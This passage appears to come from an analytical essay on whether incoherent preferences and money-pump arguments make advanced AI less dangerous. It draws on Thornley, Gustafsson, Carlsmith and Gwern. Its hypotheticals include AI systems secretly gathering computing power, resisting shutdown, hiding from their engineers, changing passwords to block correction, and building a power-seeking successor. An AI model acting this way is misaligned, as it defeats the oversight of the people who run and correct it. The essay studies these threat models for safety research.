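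Sohl-Dickstein proposes that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, and Bales mentions some evidence that fits. Humans violate the axioms in various ways, while many other animals at least roughly satisfy them. An agent that draws finer distinctions also has more preferences to keep consistent. Three options form only one group of three that might contain a cycle, but 100 options form 161,700 such groups. Bales doesn't think this is decisive, but he offers it as a reason to doubt that more work on a system must make it less exploitable.

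Another difficulty arises when an AI system designs its own replacement. The purchasing assistant prefers supplier A's paper to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. To build a consistent successor, it has to leave out at least one of these preferences. Suppose the successor prefers A to C. It will pay extra to switch from C to A, and the original assistant, which prefers C, will see this as paying for worse paper. Bales notes that this is a problem only if the assistant cares which paper the company ends up with, no matter who orders it.

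The assistant might still be wise to build the successor. They agree about A and B and about B and C, so the assistant would dislike only one of the successor's three preferences. Accepting that disagreement might lose the assistant much less than being regularly led through the whole cycle by a trader. It would not have this reason to change if it never met such a trader.

#### A theory that fits any behaviour

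There is a different problem with informativeness. Suppose an agent swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Its preferences seem cyclic, but perhaps it prefers a banana to an apple at one o'clock, a carrot to a banana at two, and an apple to a carrot at three. In that case, it got what it wanted every time and may have been maximising expected utility.

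One can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility by inventing a utility function that gives a high score to whatever the agent does and zero to everything else. A rock, for example, maximises expected utility if lying still gets the highest score. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He thinks the case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will have goals, but that plausible arguments for this exist.

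Shedding incoherence would not by itself make an agent dangerous. To predict how the agent would behave, we also need to know roughly what sort of utility function it is likely to have. Bales gives the example of one that awards a point for each chess game won, at any place or time, with no upper limit. An agent with this utility function would probably have reason to protect itself and gather resources. An agent that cared only about winning this afternoon's game could be just as coherent and have much less reason to do so.

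The same objection makes it harder to tell when an agent is defeating itself. An AI system that paid a broker's commission every week to move its work to a different rental company might be being exploited by the broker, or it might be making itself difficult to trace. We can't tell whether the commissions are wasted until we know what the system is trying to do.

### A rule for agents with incomplete preferences

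In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, disputes the argument over a different axiom, completeness. He reviewed the theorems that AI safety writers cite and found none showing that agents must either be representable as expected utility maximisers or risk ending up with something they consider worse than what they could have had. The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states which preferences a utility function can represent but doesn't mention losses. The complete class theorem does concern losses, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

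Some commenters thought his title was misleading, since there are theorems about consistent choice. But the title doesn't affect his main claim, which is that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid every money pump aimed at their incompleteness.

Thornley suggests telling incomplete preferences apart from indifference by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of money with $10 in each will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

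An agent like this could lose a dollar through two trades. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar, and a trader offers it the album in exchange for both. It has no preference either way, so it might accept. The trader then offers it the egg alone in exchange for the album. Again the agent has no preference, so it might accept. It would then have only the egg, when it could have kept the dollar too.

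Thornley proposes a simple rule to prevent this: an agent that has turned down an option should never later choose anything it likes less than that option. Under this rule, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. By its own preferences it has lost nothing, because it never preferred the egg and the dollar to the album. Keeping the album also doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg alone to the album.

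Thornley argues that the rule works in general for an agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can think ahead. Such an agent would not be left with only options worse than something it has turned down, because it would have seen this coming and taken the better option while it could. The rule also would not force it to pick the worse of two remaining options. Suppose the rule excludes B because the agent has turned down A, which it prefers to B. If the agent likes C less than B, then by transitivity it also likes C less than A, so the rule excludes C as well.

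John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had suggested that an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only for things it prefers to what it has. This rule also protects the egg and the dollar. But Thornley points out that the agent may miss a gain. If it starts with only the egg, it will refuse to swap the egg for the album, so it can never swap the album for the egg and a dollar.

Thornley's rule is less useful against cyclic preferences. Suppose the purchasing assistant swaps A for C, and a trader then offers it B. The assistant prefers B to C, but the rule forbids the swap because it has already turned down A, which it prefers to B. The rule would stop the assistant from repeating the same cycle of trades only by making it refuse a trade it wants.

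Gustafsson designed a money pump that is supposed to be inescapable for agents with incomplete preferences. It relies on the principle that a rational choice depends only on the options that are still open. Thornley sees no reason to assume that advanced AI will obey this principle, even if rationality requires it. An AI system could remember what it had turned down. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so Thornley thinks they don't work on such a system either.

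#### Whether the gaps would last

One commenter challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful AI system that would plausibly have incomplete preferences. Another suggested a system that had learned human values, including their gaps, or one that always did nothing in situations too unlike its training.

The best reply to Thornley came from the commenter Charlie Steiner, who pointed out that an agent following the rule would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Once it has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, it will refuse the egg alone, just as it would if it preferred the album. After enough trades, it may act as if it had settled preferences in most of the choices people are likely to offer it. Another commenter, Lucius, thought this defeated Thornley's argument, because decision theory is about what agents do, not how they represent their preferences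 internally. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model AI behavior.

Thornley told Steiner that he was still working out his view. He later answered Lucius that even an observer who looks only at behaviour has to assume something about what the agent cares about. Suppose an agent keeps paying to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. We should expect it to change its behaviour if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about the sequence of trades. Thornley says that once we have made such an assumption, we can tell from an agent's behaviour that its preferences are incomplete.

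Steiner's reply seems more important for judging risk, because an agent that behaves like a maximiser is as dangerous as one. But what the agent appears to maximise will depend on the order of its offers. If a second copy starts with the album and a dollar and swaps both for the egg, it will from then on refuse to trade the egg for the album alone. The two copies started with the same preferences, but the first now acts as if it prefers the album to the egg, and the second acts as if it has the opposite preference.

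The rule also requires memory. One commenter urged Thornley to take this into account and to ask whether the agent could put the same resources to better use. A system that forgot everything at the end of each conversation could follow the rule within a conversation but not across conversations. For example, a trader could offer it the album on Monday and the egg alone on Tuesday, when it would no longer remember the first offer.

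If the rule works, however, it doesn't support the self-defeat argument. An agent with incomplete preferences would be under less pressure to become an expected utility maximiser, because it could keep violating the completeness axiom without losing anything.

### Repairs that miss

Agents with cyclic preferences have a flaw to fix, but they may change the wrong preference and still have a cycle. Grace's fruit-loving agent still had one after it decided to treat oranges and pears as equally good.

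But the cycle may now cost the agent less. Suppose a trader charges it one cent for each swap to a fruit it prefers and nothing for a swap between fruits it likes equally. The agent starts with a banana.

| Swap | Price before the repair | Price after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Banana for apple | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Apple for pear | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Pear for orange | 1 cent | free |
| Orange for banana | free | free |
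| **Whole cycle** | **3 cents** | **2 cents** |

Two more repairs of the same kind would make the whole cycle free, but the agent would then be indifferent among all four fruits. It would have done better to reverse one of its strict preferences. If it came to prefer apples to pears, for example, it would rank apples first, bananas and oranges equal second, and pears last. To find this solution, it has to consider the whole cycle and not just oranges and pears, and a more capable agent is more likely to do so.

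Training could also reduce the agent's losses even if no one noticed the cycle. Training that rewarded the agent for keeping its money might make it indifferent among fruits, less willing to pay for swaps, or more suspicious of traders. All three changes would save money, but only indifference would remove the cycle.

### Where the pressure is strongest

Bales is willing to accept a weaker form of Avoidance. Developers, competition and AI-assisted research will push AGI towards being unexploitable, especially in situations it often meets, and even more so where exploitation is a serious risk. An AI system that trades currencies would probably not keep cyclic preferences among dollars, euros and yen for long, because other traders would take its money and its owners would notice. The same system might have cyclic preferences among office carpet designs and never lose money as a result.

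This weakens the self-defeat argument, which depends on incoherence severe enough to ruin an AI system's plans. The system and its developers have the most reason to remove that kind of incoherence. Milder incoherence is more likely to last, but it won't ruin many plans.

Costly incoherence might still persist if nobody knew how to remove it. Developers want models that make no random errors in long projects, but they have not yet managed to build them. An AI system might also have faults that seldom show up in training. For example, it might become very reliable at database jobs after practising thousands of them, but remain hopeless at hiding from its own engineers for six months because it had never practised that.

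But the two tasks are more alike than they look. An AI system that hid for six months would spend much of that time on ordinary work, such as writing software, managing money, and keeping track of what it had told people, all of which developers are training AI systems to do consistently. It would lack practice only in the secret work, such as deceiving the engineers who run it and recovering when they become suspicious. The self-defeat argument is most plausible for systems that developers have not yet trained to finish long projects, and for faults in the secret work that ordinary projects would never reveal.

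## The case that partly incoherent agents would still be dangerous

Some people think that to be dangerous, an AI system would need to be consistent about only a few things, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, and could be inconsistent about nearly everything else. Similarly, a trading system that is consistent about currencies but inconsistent about carpets could still make a lot of money, as long as the inconsistency didn't interfere with its trading.

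A partly incoherent system could still meet Carlsmith's conditions for a rational takeover attempt. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, only some component of the system's motivation has to concern outcomes in the world, and the rest could be muddled. His execution coherence condition applies only to choices that bear on the takeover plan.

### Office layouts and computing power

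Suppose an AI system manages an office. It prefers layout A to layout B, B to C, and C to A. But all else being equal, it always prefers more computing power to less, and staying on to shutting down.

If the system compares computing power first and uses the layout only to break ties, the cycle does not harm it. The system will never give up an hour of computing for a desk layout it prefers, so someone could offer it free changes of layout all day without reducing its computing power.

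Suppose the system will pay $10 to change to a layout it prefers, from the same account it uses to rent computers at $2 an hour. Each change then leaves it able to rent five fewer hours of computing.

| Stage | Layout | Computing time it can still afford |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 100 hours |
| After one change | C | 95 hours |
| After two changes | B | 90 hours |
| After three changes | A | 85 hours |

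The system prefers each row to the one above it. But it also prefers the top row to the bottom row, because the top row has the same layout and more computing time. So computing time is now part of the cycle, even though the system still prefers more of it whenever the layout stays fixed. If a furniture dealer keeps making offers, the system will run out of computing time after 20 changes.

Incoherent preferences about layout can also cause losses other than money. If every change of layout meant unplugging the servers for an hour, the system would lose running time even if the dealer charged nothing.

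A spending cap would limit the damage. If the system's owner allows $50 a month for furniture, the system can lose at most 25 hours of computing a month, however many offers it gets. Low stakes can also help, but not if changes can come quickly. A system that will pay only one cent for a better layout, and can rearrange the desks only once a day, will lose less than $4 a year. If the layouts were arrangements of icons on a screen, another program could offer a million changes a day, which would cost $10,000 at one cent each.

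### When a minor inconsistency spreads

These cases suggest a general condition. Say that in a given month the system has an income of *R* and its important plan needs *M*. It will make at most *n* inconsistent swaps and pay at most *p* for each, and it has a spending cap of *K*. The most it can lose is *np* or *K*, whichever is smaller, so the plan will still have enough money if

min(*np*, *K*) ≤ *R* − *M*.

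For example, a system with an income of $1,000 and a plan that needs $800 can lose up to $200 and still fund the plan. If it might make 30 swaps that lose $10 each, it could lose $300 and no longer have enough. If its total losses were capped at $50, it could still fund the plan.

The formula works for things that come in small units, such as money and computing time, but less well for secrecy. A system hiding from its engineers may not survive even one careless purchase that gives it away, so it would have to be consistent in every choice that could expose it.

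Grace has described how far an inconsistency could spread if nothing limited it. Suppose someone is equally happy with an apple or $1, and also equally happy with an apple or $2. They will swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, without minding either trade. If they also think a loaf of bread is worth $2, the loaf is worth one apple by one of their standards and two apples by the other. The inconsistency about apples now affects how they value bread, and through money it can affect how they value everything else they buy.

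Grace adds that slightly incoherent people don't seem to consider themselves indifferent between everything. She thinks incoherence could stay within a restricted region, though she says she hasn't thought this through. The office manager with a furniture budget seems to be an example, since its layout preferences are still cyclic but can cost it only $50.

However, the budget does not limit the system if the system raises it whenever it sees a layout it likes. Someone else, such as an owner or a bank, might enforce the budget, but a system gathering power in secret would probably have to enforce it itself. So it would need to be somewhat consistent about its own rules as well as about computing power.

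It would also need to be consistent about trade-offs between the things that matter. Suppose the system can run on one of three rented servers. The fastest is the most likely to shut it down, the slowest is the safest, and the third is in between. The system could prefer more speed and more safety, yet still have cyclic preferences among the servers, much as the purchasing assistant did among suppliers who differed in price and quality. Each move would cost money and might attract attention. This cycle would be more serious than one among office layouts, because the system couldn't put the choice of server in a separate budget.

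### Different projects, the same resources

The office manager has at least a steady desire for computing power, but an agent might gather resources even if it had no lasting goal. Imagine an AI system that spends one week designing a drug, the next trying to prove a theorem, and the next making a film. It could use money and computing power for all three, and every week it would have some reason to avoid shutdown. Servers it rented for the drug would still be running when it turned to the theorem, so it might end up with a lot of servers even if it never finished anything.

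A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thinks that people tend to get better at any given thing as they learn, but that their projects need not add up to one grand project. The commenter expects to take up new projects without requiring them to fit the old ones. This commenter is still very worried about AI, so a person can doubt that minds grow into single-minded optimisers without concluding that AI is safe.

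An agent might also have conflicting priorities at the same time. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes an AI system called Agent-4 that has many conflicting rules of thumb and no simple goal. Agent-4 struggles to tell which of its preferences are its real goals, so it puts off most of the question. It designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and resources and removing threats. Agent-4 can do this without first deciding what it wants the power for.

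The scenario shows that the idea is internally consistent, though a story can't show that it is likely. It also gives some support to the opposing view, because Agent-5, the system that sets out to gather power, has one clear goal. Agent-4 is dangerous partly because it can build something more coherent than itself.

### Reasons not to save

An agent may not save resources even if they would be useful for all of its changing goals. While it is working on the drug, it may prefer to use its computing time on that project immediately. Suppose there is a one in four chance that it will be working on the drug next week. If it currently cares only about the drug, it should save an hour of computing only if that hour would be more than four times as useful to the project next week as it is now. A government that expects to lose the next election has a similar reason to spend public money before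 it leaves office.

An agent could spend in one week what it had saved over many. If it has a 10% chance each week of taking up a project that uses everything it owns, it has only a 35% chance of keeping its savings for ten weeks. This matters less for resources that aren't used up. An agent that learns how to break into a company's network to steal chemical data will still know how when it wants film footage.

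An agent's priorities may also conflict directly. Suppose a system wants to publish some confidential records this week but will want to keep them private next week. It now has a reason to send them to a newspaper before it changes its mind, or to change the passwords so that it can't interfere later. It would be working against itself, as the reassuring view expects, but a system that tries to protect its current goal from its own future changes may well protect it from engineers too, which would make it harder to correct.

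Even if an agent's priorities are compatible, it would have to divide its gains among them. Carlsmith points out that an AI system that needs help from AIs with different values can probably expect less power for its own values after a takeover. Similarly, if three projects will each get a third of whatever an agent gains, a takeover could be less attractive to the agent while it is working on any one of them.

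Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe because resources are useful must also show that AI systems would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want a salary, but far fewer would commit robbery for money, and very few try to rule the world.

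Carlsmith makes a related point using the example of a person who wants to spend the week with their family and also to make a single paperclip. Taking over the world would let this person check again and again that the paperclip existed, but it would mean a month away from home, hacking computers and building infrastructure. Staying home and being slightly less sure about the paperclip could easily be the better choice. An agent that cares about other things can therefore pass up power without being a pseudo-agent in Grace's sense.

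Thorstad tested GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, by asking it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. The model refused on moral grounds. This suggests that it could recognise competing aims, but a model has nothing to lose by refusing in a conversation. One refusal is also weak evidence about an incoherent agent, which might answer differently if asked again later.

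How dangerous an incoherent agent is depends a good deal on how its priorities combine. If any priority can block a plan, adding more makes a power grab less likely, as Thorstad's scruples do. But if the agent acts on one priority at a time, adding more could make a power grab more likely. Suppose each new priority has a 5% chance of leading the agent to attempt one. An agent that goes through ten priorities then has about a 40% chance of making at least one attempt. It would still have to succeed before its priority changed, or ensure that it had a reason to continue under the next one.

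### Boards and democracies

Institutions seem to show that an agent can be both inconsistent and powerful. Bales gives the example of a company board with three members, Alice, Bob and Carol, who decide by majority vote. Suppose they are choosing between building a factory, buying a rival firm, and expanding the sales team.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
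| Alice | Sales team | Factory | Rival firm |
| Bob | Factory | Rival firm | Sales team |
| Carol | Rival firm | Sales team | Factory |

Alice and Bob will outvote Carol to choose the factory over the rival firm. Bob and Carol will outvote Alice to choose the rival firm over the sales team. Carol and Alice will outvote Bob to choose the sales team over the factory. The board's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each member's preferences are consistent.

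The same board might vote three to nil to raise another $50 million, because all three projects need money and the members can decide later how to spend it. But if Alice would rather do nothing than buy the rival firm, and expects Bob and Carol to buy it, she may vote against raising the money. The members will agree on resources only if each of them has a fair chance of getting something worthwhile.

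Bales's other example is a democracy whose aims change with its governments. One government prefers X to Y, the next prefers Y to Z, and the one after that prefers Z to X. Such a country might start a railway, cancel it, and start it again, at great expense. Yet democracies can keep large armies and collect taxes under one government after another.

Bales uses these examples to question whether AI would have to become unexploitable. He suggests that boards keep majority voting because its inconsistency does them little harm in practice, or because its benefits outweigh the harm. He doesn't regard the examples as decisive. Showing that incoherent AI would be dangerous takes a further argument, since an AI system might lack whatever lets institutions function despite their inconsistency.

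Written rules help explain how a board with cyclic preferences can still act. Suppose that, under these rules, the chair holds a vote between the factory and the rival firm, then a vote between the winner and the sales team, and then closes the meeting. The factory wins the first vote and the sales team wins the second, so the company hires salespeople. A different order of votes could have produced a different result. The board's preferences are still inconsistent, but the rules stop the members from going round the cycle and give the staff a decision to carry out.

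An AI system could follow a similar rule by considering each option once and writing down its choice. It would then have consistent plans despite its inconsistent preferences. But it would have to stick to the rule without outside enforcement, whereas courts enforce a company's articles and a country's constitution.

Laws also make institutions pass on their resources. An outgoing government, for example, usually hands over the treasury and the army to its political opponents. An AI system that foresaw a change in its own priorities might have no such duty and might sabotage what it left behind. But unless it destroyed its passwords and rented computers before its priorities changed, it would still have them afterward.

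A company that keeps changing its mind about a supply contract may have to pay damages, which gives it a reason to be consistent and suppliers a reason to trust it. An AI system plotting in secret couldn't ask a court to enforce its bargains, though one that worked through an ordinary company could. But courts, elections and the press also restrain powerful institutions, so an AI system that escaped similar checks could be more dangerous than an equally inconsistent and equally rich company.

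Human staff supply much of the continuity as well. While the board argues about its next project, employees pay the bills, keep the machines running, and ask for clarification when two orders conflict. Civil servants do much the same between governments. Staff can also refuse monstrous orders. An AI system of thousands of copies might provide the same continuity without refusing such orders, or it might provide neither continuity nor refusals if every copy started each task with no memory of the others.

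Boards and democracies are good evidence that an agent with inconsistent preferences can hold and use power. They are weaker evidence about whether such an agent could take power from people who are trying to keep it, because companies and elected governments mostly gain their power through accepted rules, and even the strongest have rivals.

### Relative and absolute coherence

A large company can be badly organised and still do far more than a well-organised small one. The commenter who described human projects proposed the terms "relative coherence" and "absolute coherence" to describe this. Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is the agent's ability to put many things together at all.

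The commenter probably agrees that Google is much more capable but less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees. A start-up's founders can settle most things by talking to each other, while a company with many thousands of staff will have teams that duplicate each other's work or have never heard of each other. Google's relative coherence has fallen because it misses many more chances to improve, but its absolute coherence has risen because it can run large data centres, which the start-up could not.

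A person can change in the same direction. The commenter suggests that an infant has perhaps five possible actions and organises them quite well around food and sleep. An adult might learn some mathematics from a textbook without connecting it to anything else they know, and also take up acrobatics. The adult can do much more than the infant but leaves many more opportunities unused.

The difference between relative and absolute coherence may explain why the argument about coherence so often makes so little progress. People who say that intelligent things are a hot mess may mean that they have low relative coherence, while people who say that a capable AI must be coherent may mean that it must have high absolute coherence, and both could be right. The commenter suspects that many people on both sides have confused the two ideas.

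Another commenter distinguishes two kinds of poor relative coherence. The textbook reader misses ways to use the new theorems together, but learning them doesn't damage what the reader already knew. Someone who keeps dropping the same commitment is worse off, because they are defeating themselves. We therefore can't tell from a low score for relative coherence whether an AI system would spoil its own plans or just carry them out wastefully.

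The second commenter also thinks that an intelligent agent can succeed despite some incoherence. Its effort is limited, and it may get more of what it wants by using its incoherent parts as they are than by making them coherent. It could then permanently disempower a less intelligent but more coherent agent. The commenter suggests that small gains in intelligence might often make up for large losses in coherence, but offers this as a hypothesis without evidence. The commenter makes an exception for agents with very ambitious or unlimited goals, which would have more reason to make themselves coherent first.

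For takeover, absolute coherence seems to matter more than how efficiently a system uses its resources. An AI system that used its resources at a tenth of their potential could still be a serious threat if it could follow a long plan consistently. But this comes close to saying that a system is dangerous if it can do dangerous things. The distinction clarifies what kind of coherence the risk requires, but not whether AI systems will have it.

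A third commenter describes a system that can solve most kinds of problem but has never learned to break a new problem into ones it has already solved. It could beat most people at most tasks and still be terrible at long projects. Its absolute coherence would be low despite its skills, so it would be reasonable to hope that it would fail at a takeover. The commenter doesn't find this very comforting, because AI companies are explicitly trying to build systems that can carry out long projects.

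### The view from the amoeba

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, replied more bluntly to Sohl-Dickstein in 2023, and *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls that reply a sufficient refutation. In Gwern's reconstruction, Sohl-Dickstein argues that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent, and that because more powerful agents are less coherent, humans have little to fear from superintelligent AI. Gwern replies that, by the same reasoning, amoebas would have nothing to fear from humans. Yet humans, whose objectives are messy and changing, kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain.

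Gwern's other examples include the US Congress, which Sohl-Dickstein's volunteers ranked near the bottom for coherence. It still passes laws that bind everyone in the country. Gwern also compares powerful agents to an insurer that takes on more contracts. The insurer's average result becomes steadier, but its largest possible bill grows. Similarly, a very powerful agent's rare failures could do more damage than a weak agent's common ones.

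This shows that incoherent agents can do harm, but Sohl-Dickstein had already accepted that incoherent AI could cause accidents. Someone who pours bleach down a drain may kill amoebas without planning to. Congress is a better example for takeover because it exercises lasting control, though with the help of courts, police and officials.

The amoeba is also a very weak opponent. It can't notice a plan against it or organise resistance, so humans can be as inconsistent as they like. Inconsistency would be much riskier for an AI that was somewhat more capable than the people watching it for trouble. Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and by many different routes. If that assumption is right, a system might need to stay consistent only briefly, and it could try another route after a lapse, but if takeover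 is difficult, a lapse could give people enough time to stop it.

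## Does inconsistency cost an agent resources?

An AI system saving up for a long-term plan can afford to waste some of its money. If it has cyclic preferences, it could lose everything, a few cents, or nothing to a money pump.

### Who would run the pump

Bales argues that vulnerability to a money pump matters only if someone is likely to run one. That person would have to know the AI system's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to trade. For example, a swindler can't exploit a system's cyclic preferences about a rare mineral without getting hold of the mineral.

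Most traders would struggle to learn that an agent's preferences are cyclic. An AI purchasing assistant might prefer supplier A's paper to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's, but a stationery shop would see only a customer that sometimes changes its order. To be sure of the cycle, the shop would have to watch the assistant choose between each pair while prices stayed the same. With 100 products there are 4,950 pairs, so a shop that saw one choice a day would take more than 13 years to see them all.

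Someone with a private copy of the assistant could put all 4,950 choices to it in an afternoon. Bales mentions that an adversary with an AI system's source code might find the system easier to exploit. But such an adversary would probably find fraud more profitable than a money pump.

### How much the agent could lose

If a trader finds the cycle and charges one cent a swap, each trip round it costs the agent three cents, so 1,000 trips a day cost $30. That is 0.3% of the income of an agent that earns $10,000 a day, but an agent that earns $20 a day would have to spend its savings to cover the loss.

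A fee that takes a share of the agent's wealth is much more dangerous. If the agent starts with $10,000 and pays 1% of its remaining money at each swap, it loses most of its money within 100 swaps.

| Swaps | Share of wealth left | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | $9,044 |
| 100 | 37% | $3,660 |
| 300 | 5% | $490 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 43 cents |

The strength of the agent's preferences limits the fee a trader can charge. *Money pumping*, an essay on the mathematics of these trades, argues that agents are vulnerable only to the extent that they deviate from the axioms. If the purchasing assistant would pay up to 50 cents to have A's paper instead of B's, 30 cents to have B's instead of C's, and 20 cents to have C's instead of A's, a trader can take at most a dollar per cycle. If its preferences were weaker, the trader would get less per cycle, though the losses could still add up over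 many cycles.

An agent can't avoid being money-pumped just by refusing to give anything up. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would give up something, however small, to get it. An agent that would never give up anything for better paper, for example, doesn't seem to prefer it in a way that affects what it does.

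The pump could stop because the agent becomes poor. A ten-cent fee may seem trivial to an agent with $10,000, but once it has only $10, it might decide that better paper is no longer worth the fee. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, therefore assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same however many fees it has paid, which may not be true of real preferences.

The trader may also stop once the swaps are no longer profitable. If each offer costs him $1, he will stop when 1% of the agent's wealth is less than $1. An agent that started with $10,000 would reach that point after 459 swaps, with about $99 left. A trader who could take only one cent per swap would never start.

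### Seeing the trader coming

An agent that knew the trader's plan might refuse to trade. Rabinowicz quotes the philosopher Frederic Schick, who argued in 1986 that a person with cyclic preferences need not act "as if he wore blinders".

An agent can look ahead by backward induction, working out what it would choose at the last step and reasoning back from there. Suppose the assistant has A's paper and knows that a trader will offer it C's, then B's, then A's again, for a cent each time. If it reached the last offer, it would have B's paper and would pay a cent for A's. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A's paper and three cents poorer. It would rather keep C's paper and be only one cent poorer, so it would refuse the second offer.

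So the first offer is a chance to buy C's paper for a cent. The assistant accepts, gets paper it prefers, and stops. Rabinowicz shows that an agent that reasons this way never ends up with something it likes less than what it started with, provided a refusal ends the trading. With slightly different preferences about the fees, the assistant would refuse even the first offer.

But a persistent trader can defeat this kind of foresight. In Rabinowicz's new pump, the trader makes three offers in all and repeats any offer the agent refuses. The result depends only on how many offers the agent accepts.

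| Offers accepted | What the assistant ends up with |
|---|---|
| None | A's paper |
| One | C's paper, one cent poorer |
| Two | B's paper, two cents poorer |
| Three | A's paper, three cents poorer |

The assistant prefers each row to the one above it. It will accept the last offer whatever has happened before, because no more offers will follow. It therefore knows that refusing an earlier offer would leave it one row higher, with something it likes less. So it accepts all three offers, even though it prefers the top row to the bottom one and knew from the start where it would end up.

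A weakness of this argument is that the assistant has to assume it would choose rationally in the future even if it had just done something it considers irrational. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call this assumption implausible and describe a pump that doesn't need it.

Gustafsson uses a pump of this kind in his book. Suppose the trader first offers to go away and leave the assistant with A's paper if it pays him a cent. If it refuses, he will offer to swap A's paper for B's for free. If it refuses that too, he will offer to swap A's paper for C's, also for free. Accepting any offer ends the trading.

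The assistant would accept the last offer, because it prefers C's paper to A's. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with C's paper, and it prefers B's to C's, so it would accept the second offer if it got that far. This means that if it refuses to pay the cent, it will end up with B's paper. It would rather have A's paper and be a cent poorer, so it pays. It could have kept A's paper for nothing by refusing every offer, but it predicts that it would accept the second one.

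Gustafsson extends this pump so that the agent pays more than a million dollars for what it already has. This requires the agent's preferences to stay the same when a small bonus, such as a penny, is added to every option. An agent with foresight could in principle lose a great deal in a single payment, but it would have to believe that the trader would go through with a very long series of offers and be unable to walk away or block his messages.

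The assistant can also avoid losing money by making a plan and sticking to it. If it decides at the start to refuse all three offers, it will keep A's paper and all its money. Rabinowicz calls this resolute choice and agrees that it protects some agents with cyclic preferences. To choose a plan, the agent needs some way of picking from A, B and C when all three are available. Rabinowicz doubts that rationality requires an agent to be resolute, and Gustafsson argues against relying on resoluteness.

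A developer could add a rule that the assistant should never pay for something it already has, so whether rationality requires this may not matter for predicting what AI will do. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* asks why arguments with such unrealistic assumptions should count in favour of acyclic preferences at all.

An agent might also dislike paying for something it could have kept for free. It could then prefer having B's paper to having bought A's unnecessarily, even if it would usually pay a cent to have A's instead. Gustafsson excludes such preferences because allowing them would let the theory fit any behaviour. But people do hate being cheated, and an AI system might too.

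These arguments are about irrationality, so they leave out traders who know more than their victims. A real swindler would probably hide the later offers. If so, looking ahead wouldn't help, and the agent would have to spot the cycle from its records.

### Waste without a swindler

Some inconsistent agents waste resources even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Omohundro's traveller, who keeps moving between San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, pays ordinary taxi drivers who know nothing about his preferences. If each ride takes an hour and costs $80, a full circuit takes three hours and costs him $240. Arbital's discussion of the pizza example points out that nobody else gains the time such an agent wastes.

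An AI system with cyclic preferences among three data centres might keep moving its work from one to the next. If it moves every day and each move takes two hours, it loses a twelfth of its working time. The data centres don't have to make it special offers, because it can read about all three on their websites.

An agent can also end up worse off through a series of small steps, each of which it prefers to take. Rabinowicz discusses a lawn that people cross to save time. One more crossing never makes a visible difference, so someone who cares about both the lawn and his time will always prefer to cross once more. If each crossing saves a minute, after 600 crossings he has saved ten hours, but there is a muddy track across the grass, and he would give the ten hours back to be rid of it. A hidden AI system could make the same mistake by using slightly more electricity each day. No single increase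 would attract an engineer's attention, but the total eventually might.

Yudkowsky's hospital administrator wastes money in a different way, by paying much more to save some lives than others. Besides the training and the transplant, the Arbital essay gives him the option of buying a dialysis machine:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene training | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
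| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | $33,333 |
| Liver transplant | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose he has $1,010,000 left and could buy up to ten dialysis machines that would each save three lives. He would save 101 people by paying for the training and the transplant, or 130 by paying for the training and ten machines. If he chooses the transplant, he saves 29 fewer people with the same money.

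The administrator could avoid this by putting a consistent price on a life, but according to Arbital this works neatly only if the options are small. With $4 million left, for example, he might have to settle for saving eight people because he couldn't afford a $5 million programme that would save 15.

A hospital administrator can value some lives more than others, but he has to do so consistently. Suppose one department moves $100,000 from a programme that would save eight old people to one that would save two children. Another department then gives up saving two children in order to save four old people. The hospital now saves the same number of children as before and four fewer old people, even though each decision might seem reasonable to the department that made it.

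An AI system with many copies could easily make this kind of mistake, because each copy would make its own decisions. Suppose two copies each have $500,000 to rent computers. One pays $2 an hour and the other pays $4 an hour for identical machines. Together they get 375,000 hours, but they could have had 500,000 if both had paid $2. A shared price list would fix the problem.

This sort of waste is less dangerous to the agent than an unlimited money pump. If the two copies made the same mistake every month, they would lose a quarter of each month's computing but keep their savings. They could still carry out any plan that needed no more than 375,000 hours a month.

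### Inconsistent shoppers

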